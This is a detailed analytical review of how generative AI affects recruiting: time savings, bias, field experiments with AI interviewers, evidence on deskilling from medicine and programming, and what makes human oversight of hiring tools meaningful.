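Relying on instinct makes recruiters feel in control again because the judgement is their own, wasn't drafted by a model and can't easily be disproved by a score. It also gives them a reason to think their employer still needs them. The recruiter with the filter worries that an avatar might one day take over interviews, so she asks candidates more about "the human experience", which she believes AI can't do. Another said she knows the "microculture" of each team and AI doesn't. She may well be right, and this knowledge gives her actual influence, but only over the candidates she meets.

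"Culture fit" is risky because it is vague enough to cover almost any preference. A recruiter who thinks a candidate wouldn't get on with the sales team may have noticed that he interrupts people, or only that he is 20 years older than they are. Even if her instincts predict performance well, nobody can check them unless she says what they are based on. One participant admitted that "there's so much room for bias". However, Surati and colleagues didn't measure bias in anyone's decisions, and recruiters judged culture fit long before ChatGPT. The interviews plausibly suggest that AI has made recruiters rely more on culture fit, but any resulting increase in bias is still conjecture.

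Many participants instead believed that AI reduces bias. The recruitment director whose team uses Gemini wants it to get "past the biases of my recruiters" and find people they would have overlooked. The chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant because someone on her team knew the person. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did well in a take-home assessment. The chief executive hired her and concluded that ChatGPT was "not biased". The shortlist did make the chief executive reconsider, but one good outcome can't show that a tool is unbiased. Her reluctance may not have been a bias either, since employers have good reason to be wary of hiring their staff's acquaintances.

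IT Brew describes an analysis of 4 million applications in which automated assessments produced unequal outcomes across racial groups. People who applied for several jobs screened by the same vendor's software were also more likely to be rejected for all of them than if the companies had decided independently. When software screens applicants and people then make the final choice by instinct, applicants face the biases of both.

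## How much time AI saves and whether hiring improves

Recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they use generative AI mainly for efficiency or profit. But "efficiency" can mean several things, and AI can improve one while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

### Four measures of efficiency

The simplest measure is the number of minutes saved on a task. If the recruiter at the software company used to spend two hours on a job description and now spends 20 minutes, AI has saved her 100 minutes.

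Net hours per recruiter are what remains of such savings over a whole week, after subtracting the time that AI itself costs her.

Time per hire and cost per hire measure the vacancy, not the recruiter's workload. Suppose the account manager job takes six weeks to fill, and the finalists spend two of those weeks waiting for the head of sales to be available. Writing the job description faster would shorten the six weeks by less than an afternoon.

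Quality of hire means how well a new employee does the job and how long they stay. Employers care about this most, but it takes months to observe, and only for the people they hired. Researchers therefore often use substitutes, such as whether finalists pass the last interview or whether new employees stay for a month.

AI may improve one measure of hiring without improving another. In Wiles and Horton's marketplace experiment, AI drafts cut the time employers spent writing job posts by 44%, but about the same share of employers hired someone with or without the drafts. An employer could also spend more hours on each vacancy and hire better people, which would look inefficient on every measure except quality.

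### A recruiter's week

A large time saving on drafting can shrink quickly. Suppose a recruiter used to spend ten hours a week writing job descriptions, questions, messages and interview summaries, and AI has cut this to two. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Saved on drafts and summaries | +8 |
| Writing and rewriting prompts | −1.5 |
| Checking the results against notes and transcripts | −2 |
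| Correcting mistakes that come to light later | −1 |
| **Net gain from her own use of AI** | **+3.5** |
| Reading 60 extra applications at two minutes each | −2 |
| **Net change since applicants and recruiters began using AI** | **+1.5** |

The recruiter's own use of AI saves her three and a half hours, though she may well think of the eight hours if someone asks how much time AI saves her.

The extra applications should be counted separately because her use of AI didn't cause them. If she went back to writing everything herself, she would lose the three and a half hours and still have the 60 extra applications to read. Even if she received 105 extra applications a week, which would reduce her net gain to zero, giving up AI would make her worse off.

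Checking the AI's output is the easiest work to skip. If a recruiter stops checking, AI appears to save her five and a half hours a week, and she will probably think even better of the tool. Over 45 working weeks, she gains another 90 hours. But if repeating a failed search takes 45 hours of staff time, two bad hires a year that checking would have prevented cancel this gain. Other staff may spend those hours, so the recruiter's timesheet can show a large saving even when the company loses time overall.

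How much a recruiter needs to check depends on how often AI output is wrong. Hudson Talent Solutions (2026), a company that runs recruitment for other employers, received 1,074 responses to a survey about AI at work. Thirty-eight percent of respondents said that AI insights had often turned out to be inaccurate, and another 56% said this had happened sometimes. Hudson sells recruitment services that combine AI with human oversight, and it doesn't say how many respondents were recruiters. The results are a reason to include checking time when estimating how much time AI saves, but the survey didn't measure how long checking takes.

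### What recruiters report

Some of the recruiters in the study by Surati and colleagues reported large time savings. The senior recruiter with the screening agent said it helped her "massively", and one director of recruitment said AI saved "60% of your day". The director may have been thinking of particular tasks instead of the whole job, since someone who got back 60% of each day could do two and a half times as much work in the same hours.

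Others described drawbacks like those in the table. The recruiter in her first year said that by the time she had typed a two-paragraph prompt, she could have read the material and worked it out herself. The specialist who called herself the deciding factor still runs Boolean searches by hand because she finds better candidates that way. Another specialist, with 11 years of experience, sometimes finds that the queries ChatGPT writes for her don't work. She fixes some herself but often just tries the tool again later. A director with 22 years of experience called checking whether applicants are real people "such a time suck". The senior recruiter's team now also spends time training everyone who joins to use its AI system, because the team has had great success with it so far.

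The recruiter with the filter, who works for an agency, gave the least favourable assessment. She thought AI might "help the day-to-day a little bit", but said nobody's numbers had "gone through the roof" and no company had "quadrupled in their placements and sales". She also said her agency was seeing a lot of turnover because "they're using AI too much".

Surati and colleagues conclude that participants reported only marginal efficiency gains and that recruiters are doing more work for worse results, but elsewhere in the paper they call the time savings "non-negligible". They say many participants thought placements had not improved much, but the quotations about flat placements and higher turnover all come from the recruiter with the filter.

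Her testimony is weaker evidence than it first seems. A company could increase its placements by a fifth, an excellent result, and still fall far short of quadrupling them. Placements are also a poor measure of time saved, because an agency can fill only as many jobs as its clients have. If every recruiter worked 10% faster and clients had the same number of vacancies, the agency would make the same number of placements in fewer hours.

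She seems to blame turnover on candidates who use AI to look better on paper than they are. She also described colleagues who use AI to make candidates' résumés more presentable, which backfires at the interview. Neither practice is much evidence of whether a recruiter who drafts her interview questions with ChatGPT makes worse hires.

She may be right, but nobody checked her impressions, or the director's 60%, against timesheets or hiring records. The finding of "marginal gains" is about what recruiters perceive.

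A survey that asked recruiters for a number of hours would have a similar weakness. Suppose teams that use AI in many parts of hiring estimate that each recruiter loses ten hours a week to poor applications, while other teams estimate seven. The number of applications might explain both the extra hours and the heavier use of AI, since a company that receives 1,000 applications per job has more poor ones to deal with and more reason to buy AI tools. The three-hour difference would therefore not show that using more AI makes recruiters lose time.

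Such a survey would also count only one kind of loss. Teams that use more AI might save 12 hours a week elsewhere, or none. To find out how AI affects recruiters' hours, an employer could give the tools to a random half of its teams and compare all the teams' timesheets a few months later.

### AI interviewers at a call-centre recruiter

Field experiments provide better evidence on hiring results because they compare what happened to real applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the largest, an experiment with AI and human interviewers. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other businesses. Between March and June 2025, people applied through PSG for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines that paid about $280 to $435 a month.

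The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. An AI voice agent called Anna interviewed one group, human recruiters interviewed another, and applicants in the third could choose. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the human interviewers, with up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. A full interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

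About 97 of every 1,000 applicants in the AI group received an offer, 12% more than the 87 per 1,000 in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

More offers are not necessarily an improvement, since recruiters may have become more lenient. They did give AI-led interviews higher scores, mostly by rating fewer of them low and more medium. However, among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. This suggests that the additional offers did not go to unsuitable people, who should have been more likely to drop out. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. This is the closest the evidence here comes to measuring quality of hire.

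Part of the improvement may have come from recruiters relying more on the language test, rather than from Anna's questions. When they reviewed AI-led interviews, they gave the test more weight and the interview less than they did after their own interviews. If the test is the better guide, PSG might get some of the same benefit by telling its recruiters to rely on it more. AI-led interviews covered more topics on average, but only slightly more of them counted as comprehensive (42%, compared with 39% of recruiter-led interviews).

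PSG's recruiters had not expected these results. Of the 173 who answered a survey after the experiment, 61% predicted that AI-led interviews would be lower in quality, and only 13% predicted that more hires would stay. Most of these respondents had already reviewed AI-led interviews. Recruiters can evidently be too pessimistic about AI, which is another reason to treat the impressions collected by Surati and colleagues with caution.

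Many applicants were more favourable. Among those who had a choice, 78% picked the AI, though they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that applicants' acceptance of an automated interview doesn't prove that the interview predicts how well they will do the job. Anna also had problems that a human interviewer would mostly avoid. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical difficulties affected 7% of interviews.

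It is less clear how much time PSG's recruiters saved. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, they took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as a human-led one, understandably, since they had not been present. A recruiter who leaves an interview to Anna therefore saves time only if conducting an interview takes longer than reviewing one she led herself. With a 15-minute interview and a five-minute review, her time per applicant falls from 20 minutes to about ten. If the review also takes 15 minutes, she spends about half an hour either way.

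PSG supplied the data but, according to the researchers, had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. The researchers also registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Google Cloud was among the funders. After the study, Jabarian became PSG's chief AI economist, an unpaid advisory position, and renewed his research partnership with the firm for five years. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, but the study's design is strong enough that they don't invalidate the result.

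The experiment covered one recruitment firm, one country and one kind of job. Jabarian told his business school, Chicago Booth, in *AI on the Job* that whether to use AI or human interviewers depends on the role and the candidates, and remains an open question.

### AI interviews for junior developers

*Better Together* instead tests an AI interview followed by a human one. The study ran on micro1, the platform that developed the AI interviewer, and two of the paper's four authors work both there and at a university.

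In the larger of its two experiments, micro1 advertised one job for a junior front-end engineer. The first version of *Better Together* counts 36,862 applicants, and the current version counts 34,493 because it excludes everyone who applied more than once. About a quarter of them went through conventional screening, and the platform invited the rest to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. A hiring manager interviewed the 64 finalists who attended and decided who passed, without knowing how any of them had been selected.

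Nineteen of the 35 finalists from the AI group passed (54%), compared with 12 of 35 from the other group (34%), if the six who didn't attend count as failures. This is the widely reported gain of 20 percentage points. Its standard error is 11.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 43. When the researchers shuffled the group labels at random, they got a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The estimate comes from only 70 finalists, so the tens of thousands of applicants don't make it more precise.

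The two versions of the paper also give different accounts of what the recruiters saw. In the first, recruiters who selected from the AI group had the interview report but not the keyword score for each résumé, while in the current version they had both. Which account is right determines whether the experiment tests the effect of adding information or of replacing it.

The smaller experiment is more convincing. It involved 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw only each applicant's résumé and its score, while others also saw the AI's report. Of the 140 finalists, 46% of those chosen with the report passed the final interview, compared with 29% of the others. The standard error is 8.5 points, so the true gain is probably between about 1 and 34 points. Since every applicant had taken the AI interview, the gain can't be due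 to less motivated people dropping out.

The report seems to have helped because the résumé scores barely distinguished between the best applicants. Recruiters who saw the report chose people with slightly lower résumé scores but better results in the AI interview. In the larger experiment, 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether candidates had shown a skill.

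However, the study doesn't measure how well anyone did the job. It shows that finalists who had done well in one technical interview were more likely to pass another. That is useful to a hiring manager with few interview slots, but some people interview well without being better at the job.

Applicants spent far more time on the AI interviews than recruiters appear to have saved. In the larger experiment, three quarters of those invited didn't complete the interview, and the rest spent about 4,170 hours on it in total. *Better Together* estimates that the recruiters' workload fell from 160 hours to 82, a saving worth about $4,300. The estimate is based on the pass rates and a standard screening routine, not on recorded hours. If it is right, applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour the recruiters saved. The time applicants spent was worth more than the time recruiters saved if an hour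 of an applicant's time is worth more than about a dollar, though a better shortlist also has some value.

Employers may also lose applicants they want. *Better Together* finds little evidence that the applicants who dropped out would have done better or worse in the AI interview. But it cites an experiment by Avery and colleagues with about 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate reduced the number who continued applying by about 53%, and especially deterred women and the most qualified applicants.

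### New information and faster paperwork

In both field experiments, AI interviews gave recruiters better information on which to base their decisions. The micro1 interviewer questioned thousands of people whom nobody would otherwise have spoken to at that stage. Anna replaced a human interviewer and covered the topics more consistently.

The recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues mostly used AI to draft documents and summarise information they already had. At best, a summary of an interview saves time and makes an important answer easier to find, since it can't reveal anything the candidate didn't say. Drafting might improve hiring indirectly, for instance if recruiters spend the saved time on longer conversations with candidates, or if a generated question draws out something they would have missed. Neither the interviews nor the field experiments tested this.

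The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Recruiters may save a few hours on drafting without hiring better people, while an employer that uses AI interviews may get better shortlists without saving its recruiters much time. Because these tools do different jobs, the 20-point gain is not a reason to buy a note-taker, nor is the recruiter's disappointment with the filter a reason to reject an AI interviewer.

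An AI interview adds more when the employer would otherwise know less about the candidate. *Better Together* used past data from the platform to predict who would pass the final interview. It measured accuracy as the chance that the prediction ranks a candidate who passed above one who failed, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding the AI's ratings to the usual information raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for everyone else.

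The software company's account manager would look after its largest customers, so good applicants should have a long record that the recruiter can check. If the company required an AI interview and a quarter of its 300 applicants completed it, as in the larger micro1 experiment, 75 applicants would remain. The strongest candidates probably already have jobs and may not want to spend 40 minutes talking to software before anyone at the company has looked at their application.

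Drafting a job description with a chatbot can also affect the AI interview. The micro1 platform bases the interview plan and the skills it tests on the employer's job description. If a chatbot adds knowledge of the healthcare sector to the account manager's job description and nobody removes it, the AI interviewer may question every candidate about healthcare and rate the answers. Recruiters who use the platform don't usually open the interview video or transcript, so they would see a rating for a skill the head of sales never asked for.

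## What deskilling means and the evidence for it

A recruiter who understood the account manager's job would notice that a rating for healthcare knowledge did not belong in the interview report. Critics of how recruiters currently use AI argue that it makes them lose the skill needed to catch such errors. The interviews with recruiters provide only their own accounts of this, but researchers have measured skill directly in some other fields, with mixed results.

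### The skills at stake

Generative AI can take over part of at least six recruiting skills and has made a seventh, deciding what to delegate, more important.

| Skill | What AI can do instead | What a recruiter without the skill might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a résumé | Summarise it or estimate the match | The candidate managed large accounts for only four months |
| Questioning a hiring manager | Turn the conversation into themes | The head of sales never explained what she means by "senior" |
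| Writing interview questions | Generate a list | No question covers giving a customer bad news |
| Searching | Write the query | The query leaves out people whose title is "client director" |
| Taking notes | Record and transcribe | The candidate answered a different question from the one she asked |
| Weighing evidence | Fill in or total a scorecard | Two impressive answers describe the same sale |
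| Deciding what to delegate | Nothing directly, though built-in features may settle it by default | The task needs her own judgement |

Some of these losses would matter more than others. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) expect that programmers will have less need to remember exact syntax as AI improves, but that people who supervise AI will still need to read code, find errors and understand the principles behind it. By the same reasoning, a recruiter probably doesn't need to remember where the brackets go in a Boolean query, but she still needs to know which job titles to search for.

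Surati and colleagues treat deciding what to delegate as a skill, and they count delegating without intention as deskilling. Recruiters had much less reason to practise this skill before ChatGPT, so most who lack it now probably never acquired it, rather than having lost it.

### Decay, missed learning, reluctance and redesign

People use "deskilling" for several changes. One is the decay of a skill someone used to have. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling this way and points out that each decision to delegate may be reasonable while the accumulated lack of practice erodes the skill. Another is missed learning, when a beginner never acquires the skill because AI has always done the work. Here, the term covers both, because either leaves an employer with a recruiter who can't do the task well.

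Reluctance is different from deskilling. A recruiter who could read 40 résumés by hand but no longer wants to has kept the skill for now, though it may decay if she avoids the task for years.

An older meaning of deskilling concerns the job instead of the person. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites Harry Braverman's 1974 work on technology and deskilling. Braverman argued that employers split skilled work into simple steps and leave the planning to managers, which makes workers cheaper and easier to control. If the software company redesigned its recruiter's job so that she only approved AI shortlists, it could replace her with someone less trained. The job would then require less skill even if she kept all of hers, and extra practice would do little to change that.

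For decay and missed learning, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a precise definition. It compares two versions of the same person, both working without AI at time *t*:

λ*ₜ* = quality of decisions after repeated AI assistance − quality of decisions if the person had never had AI assistance

A negative λ means deskilling, and a positive one means that using AI has improved the person's unaided performance. Suppose a new recruiter working unaided can pick out 60% of strong applicants, and after a year of working with AI she can pick out 65% without it. If a year without AI would have brought her to 72%, λ is −7 percentage points, and using AI has left her less skilled than she would otherwise have been. An experienced recruiter may fall from 75% to 70% because applicants' résumés have become harder to tell apart. If she would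 have fallen as far without using AI herself, λ is zero.

Researchers can't observe the same recruiter both with and without a year of using AI, so they need a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random.

### What recruiters said about their skills

Some of the accounts Surati and colleagues collected describe a reluctance to read résumés. The chief executive said, "I'm not going to read that", and compared it to reading a book. A talent acquisition specialist found many résumés wordy and liked having a tool to summarise them. Neither said they had become worse at reading résumés, and the task is dull, so people probably disliked it before 2022 too.

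The best evidence of missed learning comes from the recruiter with the filter. She and a colleague in the same line of work, who has four years' experience, use ChatGPT to research candidates' fields and write interview questions. Both knew they learned less this way. She said she would know far more if someone trained her on the technology, whereas now "I'm just reading from a prompter". This could affect her judgement of candidates, because a generated question about database design doesn't help her much if she can't tell whether a confident answer is a good one.

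The recruiter in her first year said she never wants to be in a position where "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT", and that she is trying to become more independent of it. She had hardly had time to lose any skills, so the more likely danger is that she won't learn them. But she was describing a fear about the future, and the interviewer may have raised the subject, since the interview guide included a question about whether participants would know what to do if the AI stopped working tomorrow.

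Surati and colleagues write that the unreviewed rubric suggests negligence to the point of deskilling. But the team later questioned the item themselves, so they could apparently see a problem once they looked. Momentary inattention explains the lapse at least as well as a lack of skill. The two are easy to confuse. The HBS AI Institute asks in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* whether AI erodes "skills and attention", but its evidence is Dell'Acqua's experiment, which tested recruiters in a single task and could not show whether they had lost a skill.

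The study reports that deskilling was particularly severe among junior recruiters, which is plausible because they have the most left to learn. But the interviews offer little support for this claim. Of the four people quoted on missed learning and dependence, one had one year of experience, one had four, and two did not say how long they had worked in recruiting.

Recruiters also described learning from AI. A senior recruiter with 15 years' experience said ChatGPT had taught her a lot about Excel by writing formulas and explaining why they failed. She can now write a VLOOKUP, which finds a value in a table, by herself. This is the most concrete change in ability anyone in the study reported, though it involves using spreadsheets rather than assessing candidates.

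The recruiter with the filter also gained from using AI. She pastes job descriptions into an AI tool and asks it to explain the technology in layman's terms, which helps her talk to candidates. She says they will hang up on a recruiter who mispronounces the name of a technology. She seems to learn something from the tool when she asks for an explanation, but much less when she asks for a list of questions.

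Another specialist guessed that people new to recruiting don't take as many notes as he does, but that they might have "an entirely new book of skills".

These accounts have no test of skill, baseline or comparison group, so they can't show whether λ is negative for anyone. Asking more people how confident they feel would not solve this, because confidence can fall without any change in ability. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed people three times about solving problems with AI, and the share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. But its claims about lost skill depend largely on participants' confidence.

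An employer with 100 recruiters could test whether AI tools cause deskilling. It could test all of them on the same past applications without AI, give AI tools to a random half for six months, and then test everyone again. No such experiment on recruiters appears to exist.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most discussed evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Some growths there, called adenomas, can develop into cancer, so hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

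In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors detect these growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They detected growths in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

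The study's obvious weakness is that the two periods involved different patients. The later group had more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate, but unmeasured differences may have lowered it. Zhou's summary also notes that the study doesn't report withdrawal times, which are how long doctors looked while pulling the camera back. If doctors found fewer adenomas only because they hurried more, they might have found as many as before by slowing down.

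*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the average number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the average did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% is in line with the relative fall of about 21% in the detection rate, but it was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Advanced adenomas did stay level, at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the data are compatible with a fall or rise of nearly half.

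van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the finding but prefer to call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to deciding what a growth is. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is absent or misleading. In a published reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

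A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

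| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but afterwards they showed no clear gain or loss.

The trial is reassuring but too small to rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Detection fell for three of the six and rose for the rest. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. That phase also came about 17 months after the first on average, so if practice would normally have improved their detection over that time, the lack of a clear change could mean they learned less than they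 otherwise would have. However, Pedersen and colleagues found that detection did not depend significantly on time since a doctor joined the study.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore disappear after AI is removed. This would not help most recruiters much. Like the Polish doctors, they use AI regularly, and they need their own judgement whenever the AI is wrong.

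Other research on colonoscopy suggests that using AI may not cause a lasting loss of skill. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI did not decline after their hospital introduced it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the results a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study lasted three years, during which doctors may have improved for other reasons.

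### Learning to code with an assistant

Missed learning is easier to study than decay, because researchers can teach people something new and test them the same day. Shen and Tamkin, who work at the AI company Anthropic, did this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They randomly gave half of the programmers an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Both groups could search the web and had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

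The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). They weren't significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the AI. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The groups differed most on questions about debugging, the skill closest to oversight. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin believe that people learned more by solving these errors themselves.

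The researchers also watched screen recordings and found large differences in how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
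| Began with questions, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn or better at programming. The randomised comparison shows that access to AI reduced learning, but the table is only weak evidence about how to prevent that.

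The whole experiment took about an hour, the researchers told participants to work fast, and no participant needed Trio for their job. An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no harm. Beginners who trained with an AI code generator wrote better code during training than those who trained without one, and both groups did about equally well on later tests without it. A week later the AI group did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. One possible reason for the lack of harm is that the AI group also had to modify code by hand during training.

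Results from other tasks are similarly mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had briefly used AI for mathematics and reading gave up sooner and did worse when they had to work without it immediately afterwards. It also cites a study by Karny and colleagues that found no loss or gain in skill. The paper concludes that the recent experiments do not establish lasting skill loss.

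In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. People who were struggling may have asked for help more, so this comparison alone doesn't prove the AI was the cause. Later skill was more closely related to how much people reasoned independently while they had the AI than to how often they asked it for help.

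### What carries over to recruiting

The coding trial closely resembles one situation in recruiting, where someone has to work with an unfamiliar subject right away. When the recruiter with the filter has AI generate questions about a technology and reads them out, she is doing much the same as the programmers who had AI write all their code. When she asks it what the technology does, she is closer to the programmers who asked about concepts. She would probably learn more the second way, but the trial's percentages may not apply to recruiting.

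The closest evidence on drafting is a study by Wu and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin cite. AI improved people's results on tasks such as writing a performance review and a welcoming email, but they did no better when they later worked alone. They had failed to learn from the AI, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

The colonoscopy studies are a weaker guide to recruiting. A doctor looks for the same kinds of growth in hundreds of patients, so a habit of visual search could plausibly fade within months. A recruiter's work is more varied, and she practises some of its skills elsewhere. If AI writes her interview questions, for example, she still has to listen to the answers. People also agree less about what counts as a good judgement of a candidate. How good recruiters' judgement was to begin with is a separate question.

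There is therefore better evidence that people new to recruiting, or new to the field they recruit for, miss the chance to learn skills than that experienced recruiters lose skills they already have. Until someone tests both, an employer should worry more about the recruiter in her first year than about the director with 27 years' experience.

### Why recruiters might not notice a loss

A recruiter who became worse at choosing candidates might never find out. She learns how a new employee performs only after months, and by then the hiring manager, the training and the rest of the team have affected that performance. She never learns how the people she rejected would have performed.

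Suppose a recruiter used to find six strong candidates for ten interview slots and now finds only four. A head of sales who interviews well can still hire a strong candidate, and so has no reason to complain. Even if the head of sales chose among the ten at random, and the share of good hires fell from 60% to 40%, the company would need records of about 100 hires before the change and 100 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A recruiter who fills 25 jobs a year would take eight years to make that many hires.

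Doctors don't see the growths they miss either. Hospitals instead calculate a detection rate over many examinations, assuming that one month's patients are much like the next month's. Even so, the Polish study had too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. Recruiters have no equivalent rate, because one vacancy may attract 30 strong applicants and the next only two.

A good AI tool can also hide deskilling, because the shortlists may improve while the recruiter's own ability declines. The decline will matter only when the tool makes a mistake. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as easy to detect because people do worse on assessments that previously showed they were competent, but this method works only if someone assessed them beforehand.

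In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI reported learning less, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. However, they reported this after a quiz that had just shown them what they didn't know, and recruiters rarely get such a quiz. Some recruiters noticed without one and told Surati and colleagues that they were missing out on learning, but others may have lost as much skill or missed as much learning and reported nothing.

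### Practice, training and stated reasons

The simplest remedy is to keep doing some of the work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. *AI as Teammate* also describes restoring the lost practice as the most straightforward remedy in principle. Neither paper tests how much practice is enough. A recruiter who checks the tool by judging 30 random applications before seeing its ratings also gets an hour of practice.

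Employers don't need to preserve every skill. A recruiter who no longer takes notes may listen better, and if the transcripts are reliable, that is probably worth getting worse at note-taking. Practice is more valuable for the skills she needs to catch the AI's mistakes, such as questioning the head of sales and spotting a missing interview question.

Another proposal is that juniors should learn the work before they use AI, but the evidence for a strict rule is weak. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. However, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators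 on Supporting Novice Learners* found signs that people with more programming skill benefited more from the AI, which is a reason to teach some basics first.

A less strict rule would fit this evidence better. The junior recruiter could write her own five interview questions, then generate a list with AI and explain the differences to a senior colleague. She would still have AI's help, but only after doing the thinking herself. For an unfamiliar technology, she could ask for an explanation first and then write the questions herself.

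Surati and colleagues recommend building "intentional friction" into the training of new recruiters, for example by having them explain the professional reasoning behind a gut feeling. They also suggest that employers reward meaningful checks. Nobody has tested whether this protects recruiters' skills, but evidence from other settings is somewhat encouraging. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that helps people reflect on which parts of a task to hand to an AI. On a later test without AI, people who had received this feedback performed about as well as those who had never had AI. The paper also cites earlier work in which assistants that held back answers prevented a loss of performance, but did not make people better than working without AI would have. Friction may therefore protect learning without improving it, and it takes up some of the time that AI saves.

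Whichever remedy an employer chooses, it could check the result with a short annual test. Experienced colleagues would first agree on reference answers for 40 old applications. Each recruiter would then read the applications without AI and say whom she would interview and why. The employer could also add ten AI summaries with planted errors, such as a job the applicant never held, and count how many errors each recruiter catches.

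## What makes human oversight meaningful

Meaningful oversight takes skill, time and the power to change decisions. A recruiter could catch all ten errors planted in a test and still send out bad shortlists at work, because she has half an hour for each shortlist and can't reinstate anyone the software has rejected.

### Conditions for changing an outcome

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that the purpose of oversight is mainly to reduce risk, and that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, which means she can do something that would make a relevant difference. She must have epistemic access, which means she knows enough to see the risk and what would reduce it. She must have self-control, so that she can choose that action and carry it out, which includes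 keeping her attention on the task. Finally, she must have fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests due weight.

On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They add that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that how much is enough depends on the situation.

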